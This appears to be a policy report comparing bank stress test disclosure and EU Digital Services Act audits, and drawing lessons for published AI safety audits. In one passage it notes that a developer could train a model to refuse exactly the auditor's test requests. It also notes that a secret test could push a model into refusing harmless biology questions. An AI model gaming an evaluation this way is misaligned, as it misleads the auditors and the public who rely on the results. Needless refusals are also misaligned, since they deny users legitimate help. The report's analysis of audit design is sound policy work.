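Economists have a more ambitious argument for secrecy, that the public can be better off not knowing everything. Itay Goldstein and Haresh Sapra (2014) set out its main forms in *Should Banks' Stress Test Results be Disclosed?* Bad news can start a run on a bank that could otherwise have survived. Publication can also stop banks from sharing risk with one another and tempt managers to improve the published figures at the expense of the bank's long-term health. Investors may do less research of their own when results are published, so supervisors can learn less from market prices.

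Goldstein and Yaron Leitner (2018) worked out the problem of risk-sharing in *Stress tests and information disclosure*. In a simplified example, each of three banks needs $100 in cash to survive and can raise it only by selling an asset to investors, who pay what they expect the asset to be worth. The regulator knows the expected value of each asset, but investors know only the average.

| | Expected values of the assets | Survivors if the regulator reveals nothing | Survivors if it reveals everything | Survivors if it reveals only which bank is weakest |
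|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good times | $80, $110, $125 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Bad times | $60, $90, $120 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

In good times, investors who can't tell the banks apart pay $105 for each asset, and every bank survives. Full disclosure would ruin the bank with the $80 asset. In bad times, the average is only $90, so all three banks end up short of cash if the regulator discloses nothing. Full disclosure saves only the bank with the $120 asset. But if the regulator identifies only the bank with the $60 asset, investors will pay $105 for each of the other two assets, and both banks will survive. The bank with the $120 asset is willing to sell for $105 because its asset might turn out to be worth much less than $100.

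The regulator's best choice in bad times is something like a pass/fail result, which gives investors enough information to trust the banks that pass but hides the differences between them. This partly resembles Bayesian persuasion, except that the regulator is trying to help the banks survive, which may also benefit the public.

This argument doesn't transfer well to AI developers. A weak bank in the example lacks cash, which investors provide if they have confidence in it. Public trust doesn't improve an AI developer's weak safeguards. Hiding that developer among safer companies would leave the danger in place and bring the developer more customers. The banks in the example also can't change what their assets are worth, whereas a developer can improve its safeguards and has less reason to do so if the public can't tell whether it has.

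AI developers may not face anything like a bank run either. Depositors have to hurry because the last people in line may get nothing, but a chatbot's customers don't lose money by staying after others leave. Investors could abandon a developer that needed constant funding, which might bankrupt it. A bankrupt developer could be dangerous if it stopped paying the people who protected its model weights. This is a reason to plan for what happens to the weights in a bankruptcy, but a fairly weak reason to keep audit results secret.

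Two of the drawbacks that Goldstein and Sapra describe do apply to AI. A developer could put its best people on the areas covered by the published results and neglect the rest. Researchers and journalists might also stop investigating a company once it had an official pass, even though their work has exposed problems that no auditor was asked to look for. Auditors can limit the first problem by changing what they measure. The second is harder to avoid, but publishing the evidence behind a verdict would at least give outsiders something to investigate.

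### Keeping the test itself secret

A regulator that publishes every result still has to decide whether to reveal the test beforehand. Leitner and Basil Williams (2023) studied this choice in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*. If a regulator reveals the model it uses to estimate banks' losses, banks can buy the assets whose risks the model underestimates. But if it keeps the model secret, banks may avoid socially useful investments for fear of failing the test. The regulator can reduce that fear by making the secret test easier to pass. Leitner and Williams find that revealing something about the model is still sometimes better, for example when a bank's capital shortfall would do little damage.

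By that reasoning, secrecy looks more attractive when an undetected weakness could cause a catastrophe. Developers could easily exploit a public test by training a model to refuse exactly the requests the auditor uses. But secrecy could also lead a developer that didn't know what would count as dangerous to make its model refuse harmless questions from biology students, or to delay a model that could help defend against cyberattacks.

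The Federal Reserve has been moving towards disclosing more about its bank stress tests. In 2019 it published more information about its models but declined to reveal them fully, partly because banks could have used the details to look safer without becoming safer. Banking groups sued in December 2024, arguing that the public should be able to comment on models that affect how much capital banks must hold. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed to publish the models and seek comments on them and on its test scenarios. Michael Barr, one of its governors, opposed the proposal because he thought it would weaken the test.

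The banks have a fair point about accountability, and it would also apply to an AI developer if the government restricted its model because of a secret test. Outsiders need some of the same information to judge how strict the test was.

An AI examiner could meet most of these needs without releasing the questions. It could publish in advance the dangers it tests for, the pass mark and how much effort its testers will put in, then choose new questions for each audit. A second examiner could check privately that the questions were difficult enough. After retiring a set of questions, the examiner could publish the harmless ones so that outsiders could judge how hard the test was.

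## What bank stress tests told investors

Since 2009, bank supervisors in the United States and Europe have repeatedly tested dozens of banks at once and published the results for each bank by name. Investors could trade on the results as soon as markets opened, so changes in share prices roughly show how much each result changed investors' beliefs. Few other examinations provide such good evidence of whether published results helped people tell safer companies from riskier ones or only reassured them about all the companies.

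### How a stress test works

A stress test is a supervisor's estimate of how much capital a bank would have left after a severe recession. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that comes from its owners, and it absorbs losses before depositors and lenders do. Supervisors usually express it as a percentage of risk-weighted assets, a total in which assets considered safe count for less than risky ones.

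The first big American test, in 2009, covered the 19 largest US bank holding companies, with about two-thirds of the country's bank assets. Peristiani, Morgan and Savino (2010), in *The Information Value of the Stress Test and Bank Opacity*, describe how it worked:

1. Supervisors wrote a scenario in which the recession got worse. The economy would shrink by 3.3% in 2009, house prices would fall another 22% and unemployment would rise to 8.9%.
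2. Each bank estimated its own losses and profits under that scenario for the next two years, guided by the supervisors' ranges for loss rates.
3. Supervisors challenged those figures, asked for more confidential information and made their own projections.
4. They compared the capital each bank would have left with a required minimum. Any shortfall was the bank's "capital gap", and the bank had to plan how to fill it by November.

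Suppose a bank has $8 billion of capital and $100 billion of risk-weighted assets. In the stress scenario it earns $4 billion and loses $7 billion, which leaves $5 billion of capital, or 5% of those assets. If the minimum is 6%, its capital gap is $1 billion.

Supervisors usually examine one bank at a time, focus on its current condition and keep the results secret. In 2009 they tested 19 banks together against the same scenario, so they could notice when one bank's forecast was much more optimistic than its rivals'. They also published their methods and each bank's result.

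### How researchers measure what investors learned

Most of the evidence comes from event studies. Researchers first estimate how a bank's shares usually move with the market. They then calculate the "abnormal return" around an announcement, which is the part of the price change that the usual pattern doesn't explain:

abnormal return = actual return − (usual drift + sensitivity × market return)

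Suppose a bank's shares usually stay flat when the market does and rise 1.5% when it rises 1%. If the market rises 2% on the day the stress test results come out, the bank's shares should rise 3%. If they rise 7%, the abnormal return is 4%. Researchers often add up the abnormal returns over three days, in case the news leaks early or investors respond late.

An abnormal return reflects only surprises. If investors already expect a bank to have a gap, publishing the gap may not move its share price, and a gap smaller than they expected can raise the price. An abnormal return also can't show whether investors were right to change their minds, so an event study could find a large effect even if the stress test result was misleading.

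### The American test of 2009

The Federal Reserve published the 2009 results on May 7. Ten of the 19 banks had capital gaps, totaling $75 billion. Analysts had expected $100 billion to $200 billion. Bank of America had the largest gap, at $33.9 billion, while Citigroup's was $5.5 billion, or 0.3% of its assets.

Peristiani and colleagues found that investors had largely worked out beforehand which banks would have capital gaps. Their evidence comes from late February, more than two months before the results, when officials explained how they would treat banks that fell short. Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke told Congress that "the outcome of the stress test is not going to be fail or pass" and that he saw no need to nationalize banks. The Treasury published the terms on which it would supply capital to banks that couldn't raise it privately. This was good news mainly for banks that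 might need help. Over three days, the banks that later turned out to have gaps had an average abnormal return of almost 25%, against about 2% for the others. Such a large difference would be hard to explain unless investors already had a good idea of which banks would have gaps.

Investors do seem to have learned how large the gaps were. To estimate the gaps investors had expected, Peristiani and colleagues used each bank's jump in February, reasoning that banks with larger expected gaps had more to gain from the government's reassurance. Among banks with similar jumps, those with larger gaps did worse when the results came out in May. So the dollar figures helped investors sort the banks, and investors would have learned little from a list of the banks that fell short.

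This is decent evidence, but it comes from only 18 banks, because one of the 19 had no publicly traded shares. The February jump is also an imperfect measure of what investors expected. Shares in a fragile bank may rise sharply on any good news, regardless of the gap investors expect.

The gaps were also partly the result of negotiation. That May, The Wall Street Journal reported that banks had pressed the Federal Reserve to reduce its estimates, and that an early figure for Citigroup was about $35 billion. Some of the reduction may have been justified, but the banks were bargaining over the numbers investors learned the most from.

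### Eighteen banks on one day

*Banking stress test effects on returns and risks* (Neretina, Sahin and de Haan, 2014) reassessed the American tests and found that the 2009 results had no statistically significant effect on bank shares, although its estimates of the abnormal returns were larger than those of Peristiani and colleagues. In the table, an asterisk marks a return that the researchers judged significant at the 5% level.

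| Event and study | Banks with a gap | Banks without a gap |
|---|---|---|
| February explanation, Peristiani and colleagues | +24.6%* | +1.9%* |
| February explanation, Neretina and colleagues | +31.6%* | +10.7% |
| May results, Peristiani and colleagues | +12.8%* | +3.1%* |
| May results, Neretina and colleagues | +17.3% | +11.3% |

The two groups of researchers disagree mainly about how much one can conclude from 18 banks. Bank shares tend to rise and fall together for reasons unrelated to a stress test, so the returns of 18 banks on the same day aren't 18 independent pieces of evidence. If the abnormal returns of any two banks have a correlation of 0.3, the average of 18 banks is only about as reliable as the average of three independent ones, because 18 / (1 + 17 × 0.3) is about 3. Peristiani and colleagues tried to limit this problem by comparing groups of banks instead of individual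 ones. Neretina and colleagues corrected for it more explicitly, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

The correction is sensible, especially for such a turbulent period. But it applies to the average effect of the results, so it doesn't directly contradict the finding that banks with unexpectedly large gaps did worse than the others. A test could help investors tell weaker banks from stronger ones and still have no clear effect on the banks' average share price.

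The same three economists later softened their conclusion. The journal version of their paper, *Banking stress test effects on returns and risks* (Sahin, de Haan and Neretina, 2020), reported that stock markets had on the whole reacted positively to stress test results, and that the cost of insuring banks' debt had consistently fallen. They found smaller and statistically weaker effects for the tests after 2009.

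Both groups found that the stock prices of banks later shown to have capital gaps jumped significantly in February 2009. The stock market therefore responded most clearly to news about what the government would do with weak banks, before the government had published any information about their condition.

### Later American tests

The Federal Reserve made stress tests a regular exercise in 2011. Studies of banks' average stock returns found significant effects on some dates and not on others. *Evaluating the Information in the Federal Reserve Stress Tests* (Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner, 2015) argued that averages were the wrong measure. If good news raises one bank's shares by 3% and bad news lowers another's by 3%, the average change is zero, even though the results helped investors tell the two banks apart.

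They therefore measured how far each bank's shares moved in either direction. Over nine disclosure dates from 2009 to 2015, the average abnormal move for tested banks was 2.75%. The moves were larger than usual on all nine dates, and significantly so on seven. Trading in the banks' shares also increased, as one would expect if investors had learned something. The effects were larger for banks with more debt and riskier business.

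Shares in large banks outside the test moved almost as much, by 2.38%, so not all of this movement came from investors distinguishing between the tested banks. Among the untested banks, those whose shares usually followed the tested banks' moved the most. Investors seem to have used the results partly to revise their view of the whole industry, and a strict audit of five AI developers might similarly change people's opinion of a sixth.

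Flannery and colleagues found no sign that outsiders stopped investigating banks once the banks had official stress test results. The banks tested since 2009 gained about four more stock analysts each than other large banks did, and analysts' forecasts didn't get worse. This is reassuring, but analysts can earn money from a better forecast of a bank's profits, while the researchers and journalists who study AI developers have much less to gain from a better estimate of catastrophic risk.

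A move in a bank's share price may also have little to do with its safety. Until 2019 the Federal Reserve published two sets of stress test results about a week apart. The first set showed how much capital each bank would have left if it kept its dividends and share buybacks at the previous year's level, and it had no direct regulatory consequences. In the second set, the Federal Reserve could reject a bank's plans to pay its shareholders. *The Information Content of Stress Test Announcements* (Guerrieri and Modugno, 2021) used the time between the two releases to separate these two kinds of news.

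In the first set, when a bank's lowest capital ratio was one percentage point higher than in the previous year's test, its share price rose by about 0.2%. Its credit default swap (CDS) spread, the yearly price of insuring its debt against default, fell by about 0.4 basis points (0.004 percentage points), so insuring $10 million of its debt would cost about $400 less a year. Investors treated the results as evidence about safety, but the effect on prices was tiny.

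When the Federal Reserve objected to a bank's payout plan a week later, the bank's shares fell by about 2.1%, but its CDS spread didn't change significantly. Shareholders had lost dividends, while lenders apparently saw little added risk of default. A fall in an AI developer's valuation after a bad audit could likewise reflect the cost of a delayed release rather than a belief that its models were dangerous.

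### Whether the results became predictable

Paul Glasserman and Gowtham Tangirala argued in *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?* (2016) that the American results had become more predictable and so less informative. For banks in both the 2013 and 2014 tests, the Federal Reserve's projected losses in the two years were almost perfectly correlated, so an investor could have made a good guess at the 2014 projections from the 2013 ones.

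Flannery and colleagues disputed the conclusion. They found that investors' responses were smaller after 2012 but didn't decline significantly between 2013 and 2015. Both groups may be right about what they measured, because projected losses can follow last year's pattern while investors are still surprised by how much capital a bank has left or by the Federal Reserve's opinion of the bank's management.

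Predictable results can still be accurate. If five developers' safeguards barely changed from one year to the next, an accurate auditor would report much the same thing twice. Predictability is a problem if a bank or developer learns to prepare for one familiar scenario. Glasserman and Tangirala suggested using a greater variety of scenarios.

### Ireland and Dexia

European supervisors produced the best-known failures of stress testing. The Committee of European Banking Supervisors published results for 91 banks on July 23, 2010. To pass, a bank had to keep a ratio of at least 6% for Tier 1 capital, a broad measure of capital. Only seven banks failed, and together they needed €3.5 billion. Allied Irish Banks passed with 6.5% and Bank of Ireland with 7.1%.

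Four months later, Ireland agreed to an €85 billion rescue programme with the European Union and the International Monetary Fund, including up to €35 billion for its banks. In December the government took control of Allied Irish. The Irish central bank then ran its own test and hired the investment company BlackRock to estimate loan losses. In March 2011 the central bank announced that four Irish banks needed €24 billion. Allied Irish, which had passed the European test eight months earlier, needed €13.3 billion of that.

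The supervisors had assumed too little damage. They applied losses only to government bonds that banks held for trading, although banks held most of their government bonds for the long term. They also greatly underestimated how badly Irish property loans could perform.

Investors seem to have believed the 2010 results at first. Ahnert, Vogt and colleagues (2020), in *Regulatory Stress Testing and Bank Performance*, found that banks that passed in 2010 had an average abnormal return of 1.14% when the results came out, the largest for any of the five European tests they studied. Some of that may have been a reasonable response to other information in the results. But the 2010 test missed the trouble in Ireland, so a large response is poor evidence that an examination was accurate.

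A new agency, the European Banking Authority (EBA), ran the next test and published the results on July 15, 2011. The test used a stricter definition of capital, with a pass mark of 5%. Eight of 90 banks failed, with a combined shortfall of €2.5 billion. Dexia, a French-Belgian bank, passed with 10.4%. That October, Belgium agreed to buy Dexia's Belgian retail bank for €4 billion, and Belgium, France and Luxembourg agreed to guarantee up to €90 billion of the group's borrowing.

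Dexia had funded long-term loans and bonds with short-term borrowing, which left it vulnerable to a sudden loss of funding, as Silicon Valley Bank later was. As the debt crisis spread, lenders stopped renewing their loans while Dexia still had capital on paper. The EBA's pass mark was based on capital, so even an accurate estimate of Dexia's capital ratio would not have shown whether it could survive a run.

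Investors had apparently become more sceptical by 2011. Ahnert and colleagues found an insignificant abnormal return of 0.11% for tested banks, and suggest that supervisors had lost credibility by missing the problems at Irish banks. Those banks had needed rescuing within months of the earlier test, so investors quickly got better evidence of how lenient the supervisors were and had good reason to put less weight on a pass.

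### Whether the data did what the verdicts did not

The pass-or-fail results of the 2011 test were uninformative, but the EBA also published about 3,200 pieces of data for each bank, compared with 149 in 2010. The data included each bank's holdings of different countries' government bonds.

*Supervisors as Information Producers* (Giovanni Petrella and Andrea Resti, 2013) found that the 2011 stress test results gave investors useful information. Sahin and colleagues describe the market response it found as significant but modest. Investors hadn't been able to predict the results, and they responded not only to the data on banks' existing condition but also to the estimates of how each bank would do in the scenario.

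Still, the data let readers run a harsher test than the EBA had. For example, a bank with €10 billion of capital and €100 billion of risk-weighted assets would pass easily, with a ratio of 10%. But an investor might see that it holds €8 billion of Italian bonds and €4 billion of Greek ones, and think they could lose 20% and 60% of their value. Those losses would total €4 billion and cut the bank's ratio to about 6%. The investor could do the same for every other bank in the test and rank them, whatever pass mark the supervisor chose.

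Some other evidence suggests that investors wanted this information. According to Neretina and colleagues' summary of a study by Bischof and Daske, shares in banks that voluntarily disclosed details of their government bonds became easier to trade, while shares in banks that didn't became harder to trade. Ellahie, cited by Flannery and colleagues, found that the 2011 results helped investors distinguish strong banks from weak ones but increased uncertainty more broadly. Critics expect AI audits to do the opposite, reassuring people without helping them tell which developers are safer.

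The published data mostly covered capital and the assets a bank might lose money on, so they were much less useful for judging whether lenders would stop lending to Dexia. Published evidence can help outsiders correct an examiner's mild assumptions, but it may not help them with a question the examiner never investigated.

### Twelve tests together

Ahnert and colleagues pooled seven American and five European tests from 2010 to 2018. On the first trading day after the results, banks that passed had an average abnormal return of 0.5%, and banks that failed had one of −1.74%. The cost of insuring a bank's debt fell if it passed and rose if it failed.

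The estimate for failing banks is uncertain because it comes from 31 failures, compared with 361 passes. It is significant only at the 10% level, and the researchers warn against reading too much into so few failures. An earlier version covering ten tests, *The Impact of Regulatory Stress Testing on Bank's Equity and CDS Performance* (Ahnert, Vogt and colleagues, 2018), put the figure at −2.06%, using 29 failures. An AI audit regime with five large developers would take decades to record as many failures, unless it was very strict.

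Tested banks as a group lost about 0.21% when supervisors announced the tests and gained about 0.33% when the results came out. The combined effect was too close to zero to distinguish from chance. That fits the principle that a rational audience shouldn't expect a test to make it more confident on average. Investors may have marked banks down while they waited for the results, then reversed this once they had them.

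Investors responded more strongly to a bank's first test than to later ones. Banks gained 0.71% when they passed their first test and 0.42% when they passed a later one. AI audits may also be most informative in their first year, though the first auditors in Illinois could have little conduct to examine.

Ten of the 16 American failures were for weaknesses in how the bank planned its capital, and six were for too little capital. The planning failures are the closest equivalent in banking to a bad report on an AI developer's internal controls. Investors reacted about as negatively to them as to capital shortfalls, but a bank that failed for either reason could face limits on its dividends, so shareholders may have been responding to that penalty.

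Outsiders could also predict most of the outcomes. A model that used public data, such as a bank's spare capital and its bad loans, correctly classified 139 of 142 passes and 6 of 8 failures in tests the researchers had not used to build it. It was right 97% of the time, only slightly better than the 95% that someone would have achieved by predicting that every bank would pass. The model was more useful for identifying likely failures. It picked out nine banks as likely to fail, and six of them did.

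Banks could make similar predictions about themselves. Those the model predicted would fail raised disproportionately more capital in the 180 days before the results, while the others did not. This is fairly good but not conclusive evidence of discipline. Extra capital makes a bank safer whatever the supervisor concludes, but a weak bank might have needed more capital anyway.

### Why some tests were more informative than others

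| Test | Banks tested | Banks short of capital | Total shortfall | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, May 2009 | 19 | 10 | $75 billion | The ten, with several others, raised $100 billion of common equity |
| Europe, July 2010 | 91 | 7 | €3.5 billion | Ireland took control of Allied Irish in December |
| Europe, July 2011 | 90 | 8 | €2.5 billion | Three governments rescued Dexia in October |
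| Europe, October 2014 | 130 | 25 | About €25 billion | Twelve of the 25 had already filled their gaps |

The first difference is that the American tests were more severe. American supervisors found that more than half of the banks needed capital, so a clean result was informative. In 2010, European supervisors passed 92% of banks in the middle of a debt crisis and found a total shortfall smaller than what Allied Irish alone turned out to need. Investors also had plenty of outside evidence that European banks were in worse trouble than the results suggested.

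Even a severe stress test can fail if the examiner measures the wrong thing. In *Testing Macroprudential Stress Tests* (2014), Viral Acharya, Robert Engle and Diane Pierret criticize the use of risk-weighted assets. European rules let banks treat euro-area government bonds as almost riskless, so a bank could hold very large amounts of them and still report a high capital ratio. Suppose a bank has €12 billion of capital and €500 billion of assets, which risk weighting reduces to €120 billion. Its official capital ratio is 10%, but a 2.4% fall in the value of its assets would wipe out its capital.

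Acharya and his coauthors compared the official rankings of banks with a ranking they built from market prices. The two agreed poorly when supervisors measured capital against risk-weighted assets, and better when the comparison used total assets. Banks that looked strongest by the official measure in 2011 did no better than the rest as the crisis got worse, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use the results to tell strong banks from weak ones. Market prices are an imperfect benchmark, though, because they can be wrong and can reflect investors' guesses about which banks the government will rescue.

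A study of the European tests by Philippon, Pessarossi and Camara, which Guerrieri and Modugno discuss, found that the tests' estimates of banks' sensitivity to economic shocks predicted the banks' later losses relatively well. So the detailed estimates could be useful even when the pass mark and the scenario were too lenient.

The US and European tests differed in their backstops as well as in severity, measurement and published data. A backstop is the money or powers that a government holds ready to deal with a bank that fails. In 2009 the US Treasury stood ready to supply capital to any tested bank that couldn't raise it privately, and only GMAC needed to use this programme. Europe had no agreed way to treat banks that failed, and some of the governments responsible for weak banks were short of money.

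Miguel Faria-e-Castro, Joseba Martinez and Thomas Philippon explain in *Runs versus Lemons* (2017) why a backstop affects what a government is willing to reveal. In their model, a government in a crisis has two bad options:

- If it reveals little, investors can't tell strong banks from weak ones. They charge all of them a high price for money, and good banks stop borrowing and lending.
- If it reveals a lot, strong banks can borrow again, but lenders may run from the weak ones.

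A government with enough money to protect weak banks from a run can safely reveal more. For example, suppose four of 20 banks each need €5 billion. A government with €20 billion to spare can name all four. One with €5 billion can rescue only one, so it has a strong reason to use a mild test that few banks fail. The richer government may even spend less in the end, because private investors who trust the results supply much of the capital.

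The model fits 2009 well and also fits Ireland, where the central bank announced the €24 billion shortfall only after the rescue programme had set aside money for the banks. But these are a few cases chosen with hindsight. Ahnert and colleagues found no significant difference between the market effects of American and European tests. They had expected this, because the American tests had the more credible backstop while European supervisors published far more data. With only 31 failures, they were also unlikely to detect a difference unless it was very large.

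### Which of these conditions AI audits would share

AI audits would have few of the features that made the 2009 test informative. Supervisors gave every bank the same scenario at the same time and published each bank's capital gap in dollars. Neither the Illinois law nor the July text of the FRONTIER Act requires auditors to use the same tests or a common scale. Neither calls for anything like the data European supervisors published in 2011. Lawmakers could change this, for example by making every auditor run the same tests in the same month.

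AI regulators would need a different kind of backstop. A developer that fails an audit probably won't face a run by its customers, so the government wouldn't need billions of dollars ready. But officials could still hesitate to fail a company whose models hospitals and government departments use. A plan for keeping an older, safer model in service while the developer repaired the new one would make that decision easier. Without such a plan, AI examiners could have the same strong reason European supervisors had in 2010 to find only problems small enough to handle.

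Measuring what outsiders learned from an AI audit would also be much harder. Alphabet and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, so an audit of catastrophic risk might barely move their share prices even if it was very informative. An AI developer's investors would also bear little of the harm from a catastrophe, so they have less reason to estimate the danger carefully than someone who sells insurance on a bank's debt and loses money if the bank fails.

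Researchers could get around this by asking a panel of experts, before each audit comes out, to predict every developer's result and estimate the developer's risk, then asking for new risk estimates afterwards. Comparing the two sets of estimates would let them separate sorting from reassurance. The survey would be cheap, but it would have to start before the first Illinois audits appear.

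## Published audits of technology platforms

The closest working precedent for published AI audits is the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA). It requires the largest online platforms and search engines to assess and limit the risks their services pose to society, and to have an outside auditor check their compliance every year. As in Illinois, the company writes the risk document, hires the auditor and publishes the result. The European Commission, which enforces the act on these platforms, has since fined or charged several of the audited companies, so outsiders can compare the auditors' conclusions with the Commission's.

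### How the audits work

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires audits of services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each company hires its own auditor, which can give the auditor an incentive to be lenient. In *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, Albert (2025) counted 19 audits in the first round. The accounting firms EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of them.

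The audits cover dozens of duties, some as simple as publishing a contact address. Those closest to AI safety are in Articles 34 and 35. Article 34 requires a platform to identify and assess "systemic risks", such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections and children. Article 35 requires it to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them. An auditor who took Article 35 literally would judge whether the measures were adequate as well as whether the platform had complied.

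An audit goes through four steps:

1. The platform gives the auditor its data and its own benchmarks, such as what it takes "promptly" to mean.
2. The auditor reaches a conclusion on each duty: positive, positive with comments, or negative. A positive conclusion requires "reasonable assurance", which X's first auditor described as comfort short of a guarantee.
3. The auditor combines these conclusions into an overall opinion. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative.
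4. The platform responds to the auditor's recommendations in an implementation report. It must publish the audit report within three months of receiving it, but may redact sensitive material.

"Positive with comments" still means the auditor found that the platform complied. According to Eurlexa's copy of the audit rules, the comments can be suggested improvements or remarks on the platform's benchmarks. An auditor can therefore doubt the benchmark and still find that the platform complied.

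### The first two rounds

The first round of reports came out at the end of 2024 and the second in late November and early December 2025. The table shows the results for eight platforms, drawn from KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) and Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. KPMG is one of the auditors, so it has an interest in how the audits look.

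| Platform | Any negative conclusion in 2024? | Overall opinion in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| X | Yes | Negative, but with no negative conclusion on any duty |
| Facebook | Yes | None |
| Instagram | Yes | None |
| TikTok | Yes | Negative |
| YouTube | Yes | Negative |
| Snapchat | Yes | Positive with comments |
| Wikipedia | No | Negative, with the largest share of negative conclusions |
| Stripchat (pornography) | Not yet audited | Positive |

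The overall opinions are almost useless for comparing platforms because nearly all of them are negative. In 2025, 19 of the 23 audited services got a negative opinion. Google noted in its response that EY had found its five services compliant with 331 of 352 duties, or 94%, but that they still got negative opinions because a single failure is enough to produce one.

The same label can also mean different things. X's auditor in 2025, the accounting firm BDO, would have given it "positive with comments" if the Commission hadn't been investigating it. Because of the investigations, BDO left ten provisions without a conclusion and made the overall opinion negative. Facebook and Instagram had the same problem, but their auditor gave no overall opinion. A reader might well think that X had done worse than Facebook, when the auditors had only reported missing conclusions differently.

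Conclusions on individual duties are more informative. KPMG found that the share that were fully positive in 2025 ranged from 35% at one platform to 100% at another. But the auditors used different tests and didn't always describe them, so differences between auditors may explain part of that range. Wikipedia's poor result is also partly due to how KPMG counted conclusions. Wikipedia's auditor gave one conclusion for each article of the law, and KPMG applied it to every duty in that article.

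Across all platforms, negative conclusions fell from 11% in the first round to 6% in the second, while positive ones rose from 72% to 79%. The audits may have led platforms to improve. For example, on each duty concerning recommender systems, the software that chooses what users see, between 13% and 25% of platforms received negative conclusions in 2024, and none did in 2025. But negative conclusions on the duty to tell people promptly what happened to their reports of illegal content rose from 15% to 43%. In *From First to Second Iteration*, the civil-society groups Liberties and EPD reviewed what platforms wrote about elections and public debate in their second risk reports and found no substantive change. So the fall in negative conclusions isn't good evidence that platforms got better at managing these risks.

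### What auditors did with systemic risk

In the first round, most auditors checked whether a platform had a documented process for assessing risk and whether it had linked each risk to a measure for addressing it. Albert found that they mostly avoided judging whether the platform had identified the right risks or done enough about them. For example, platforms must reassess risk before launching a feature likely to have a critical impact, and at least three auditors recommended a clearer policy on when to do this. To find that a platform should have assessed a particular feature, the auditors would have had to decide what counts as critical.

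EY took a similar approach to YouTube. Holznagel's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) reports that EY inspected the criteria and thresholds YouTube used to score its risks but apparently made no assessment of its own. EY also declined to give an opinion on the design, operation or monitoring of YouTube's algorithms, saying that algorithms may not work consistently as intended. Holznagel argues that this possibility is a reason to test them.

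Auditors also let the companies interpret the law. EY's contract with Meta ruled out "opinions of legal interpretation", and Holznagel found no instance in the Facebook audit where EY interpreted the law or called Meta's interpretation insufficient. The law requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post manifestly illegal content. Facebook took this to mean blocking users for 24 hours after seven violations in a year. An auditor who accepts that definition can establish that Facebook applied it, but not whether the law allows such a lenient rule, which is the more important question.

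Still, the audits made such definitions public, which Holznagel considers one of their few real benefits. Readers can compare Facebook's seven violations with the number at another platform without trusting either auditor.

In the first round, auditors gave no opinion on whether AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok had met the main systemic-risk duties in Articles 34 and 35, because the Commission was investigating the platforms over those duties. The European Contact Group, an industry body to which EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO belong, advises auditors in many cases to withhold an opinion during such an investigation. EY skipped 14 provisions for Facebook, and KPMG skipped six for TikTok.

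The auditors argue that they can't give a conclusion because the Commission may hold important evidence they haven't seen. This is a weak reason, since someone else may always have more evidence, and an auditor could report what it found and say what might change its conclusion. Holznagel found nothing in Article 37 that allows auditors to skip duties under investigation, and EY wrote that Facebook had cooperated fully. Albert suggests that auditors also fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them. This worry is understandable, but it leads them to withhold opinions on the duties that outsiders most need to know about. When Albert wrote in December 2025, the Commission had not formally said whether it accepted the practice.

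A platform's duties can go without an audit opinion for years. The Commission opened proceedings against Meta in April 2024. On December 3, 2026, it preliminarily found that Meta had failed to assess and address the risk of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, according to Xinhua's *EU says Meta breaches Digital Services Act* (2026). The Commission said that this risk had stayed largely unchanged across Meta's first four annual risk reports. A yearly auditor should be well placed to notice such a pattern, but in the first round of audits EY gave no opinion on Facebook's duties to assess and address risks.

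### Whether the audits had flagged X's breaches

X is the best test case because two auditors had examined it before the Commission reached a final decision against it. On December 5, 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches (Pingen, 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*). X had sold blue "verified" checkmarks in a way that deceived users, kept an inadequate public archive of its advertisements, and obstructed researchers who wanted public data.

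The consulting firm FTI carried out the first audit, which X published as *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024). The second is BDO's *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025).

| Duty | FTI, 2024 | BDO, 2025 | Commission, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deceptive design | Negative | No conclusion | Breach |
| Public archive of advertisements | Positive on its contents, positive with comments on its search tool and its records of removed advertisements | No conclusion | Breach |
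| Researchers' access to public data | Positive | No conclusion | Breach |

FTI flagged one of the three, perhaps for a different reason. In its summary, FTI criticizes X for having no established process to find manipulative designs, but doesn't mention the checkmark there. The Commission examined the facts in more detail and calculated that X's staff spent an average of only 53 to 79 seconds reviewing each application for verified status, according to Fabbri (2026), in *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*.

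If the Commission is right, FTI was also wrong about the archive. FTI thought the search tool was impractical but concluded that the archive contained all the information the law requires. The Commission found that essential data were missing. FTI finished its work in late August 2024, six weeks after the Commission had published preliminary findings against X on all three subjects. So even an auditor that was willing to criticize its client and had been publicly warned where to look cleared X on one of the three duties and found only minor problems with another.

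FTI was nevertheless the most informative of the first-round auditors on systemic risk. It was the only one to give negative conclusions under Articles 34 and 35, and did so while the Commission was investigating X over the same duties. It found that X had not properly assessed how its recommender systems contributed to risk, and that X's measures against systemic risk were ineffective. Albert reports that X refused to carry out FTI's related recommendations, citing the investigation, and then replaced FTI with BDO. AliExpress was the only other platform among the original 19 to change auditors.

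BDO gave X no negative conclusions. It gave positive conclusions, some with comments, on several duties that FTI had found X failed, such as protecting children and explaining recommender systems. Because X changed auditors between the two rounds, readers can't tell from the verdicts whether X improved or BDO was more lenient. BDO gave no conclusion on ten provisions, including those where FTI had found the most serious problems.

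### Other platforms the Commission has charged

Castanet's *EU accuses Meta and TikTok of breaching transparency rules* reports the Commission's preliminary view, reached in October 2025, that Facebook and Instagram had made it hard for users to report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions, and that both Meta and TikTok had restricted researchers' access to data. A year earlier, EY had left out conclusions on duties in all three subjects for Facebook, and KPMG had left out its conclusion on the duty about researchers' access for TikTok. The missing conclusions were a fairly good sign of where charges would follow, but the auditors had left them out because of the Commission's investigations, which readers already knew about.

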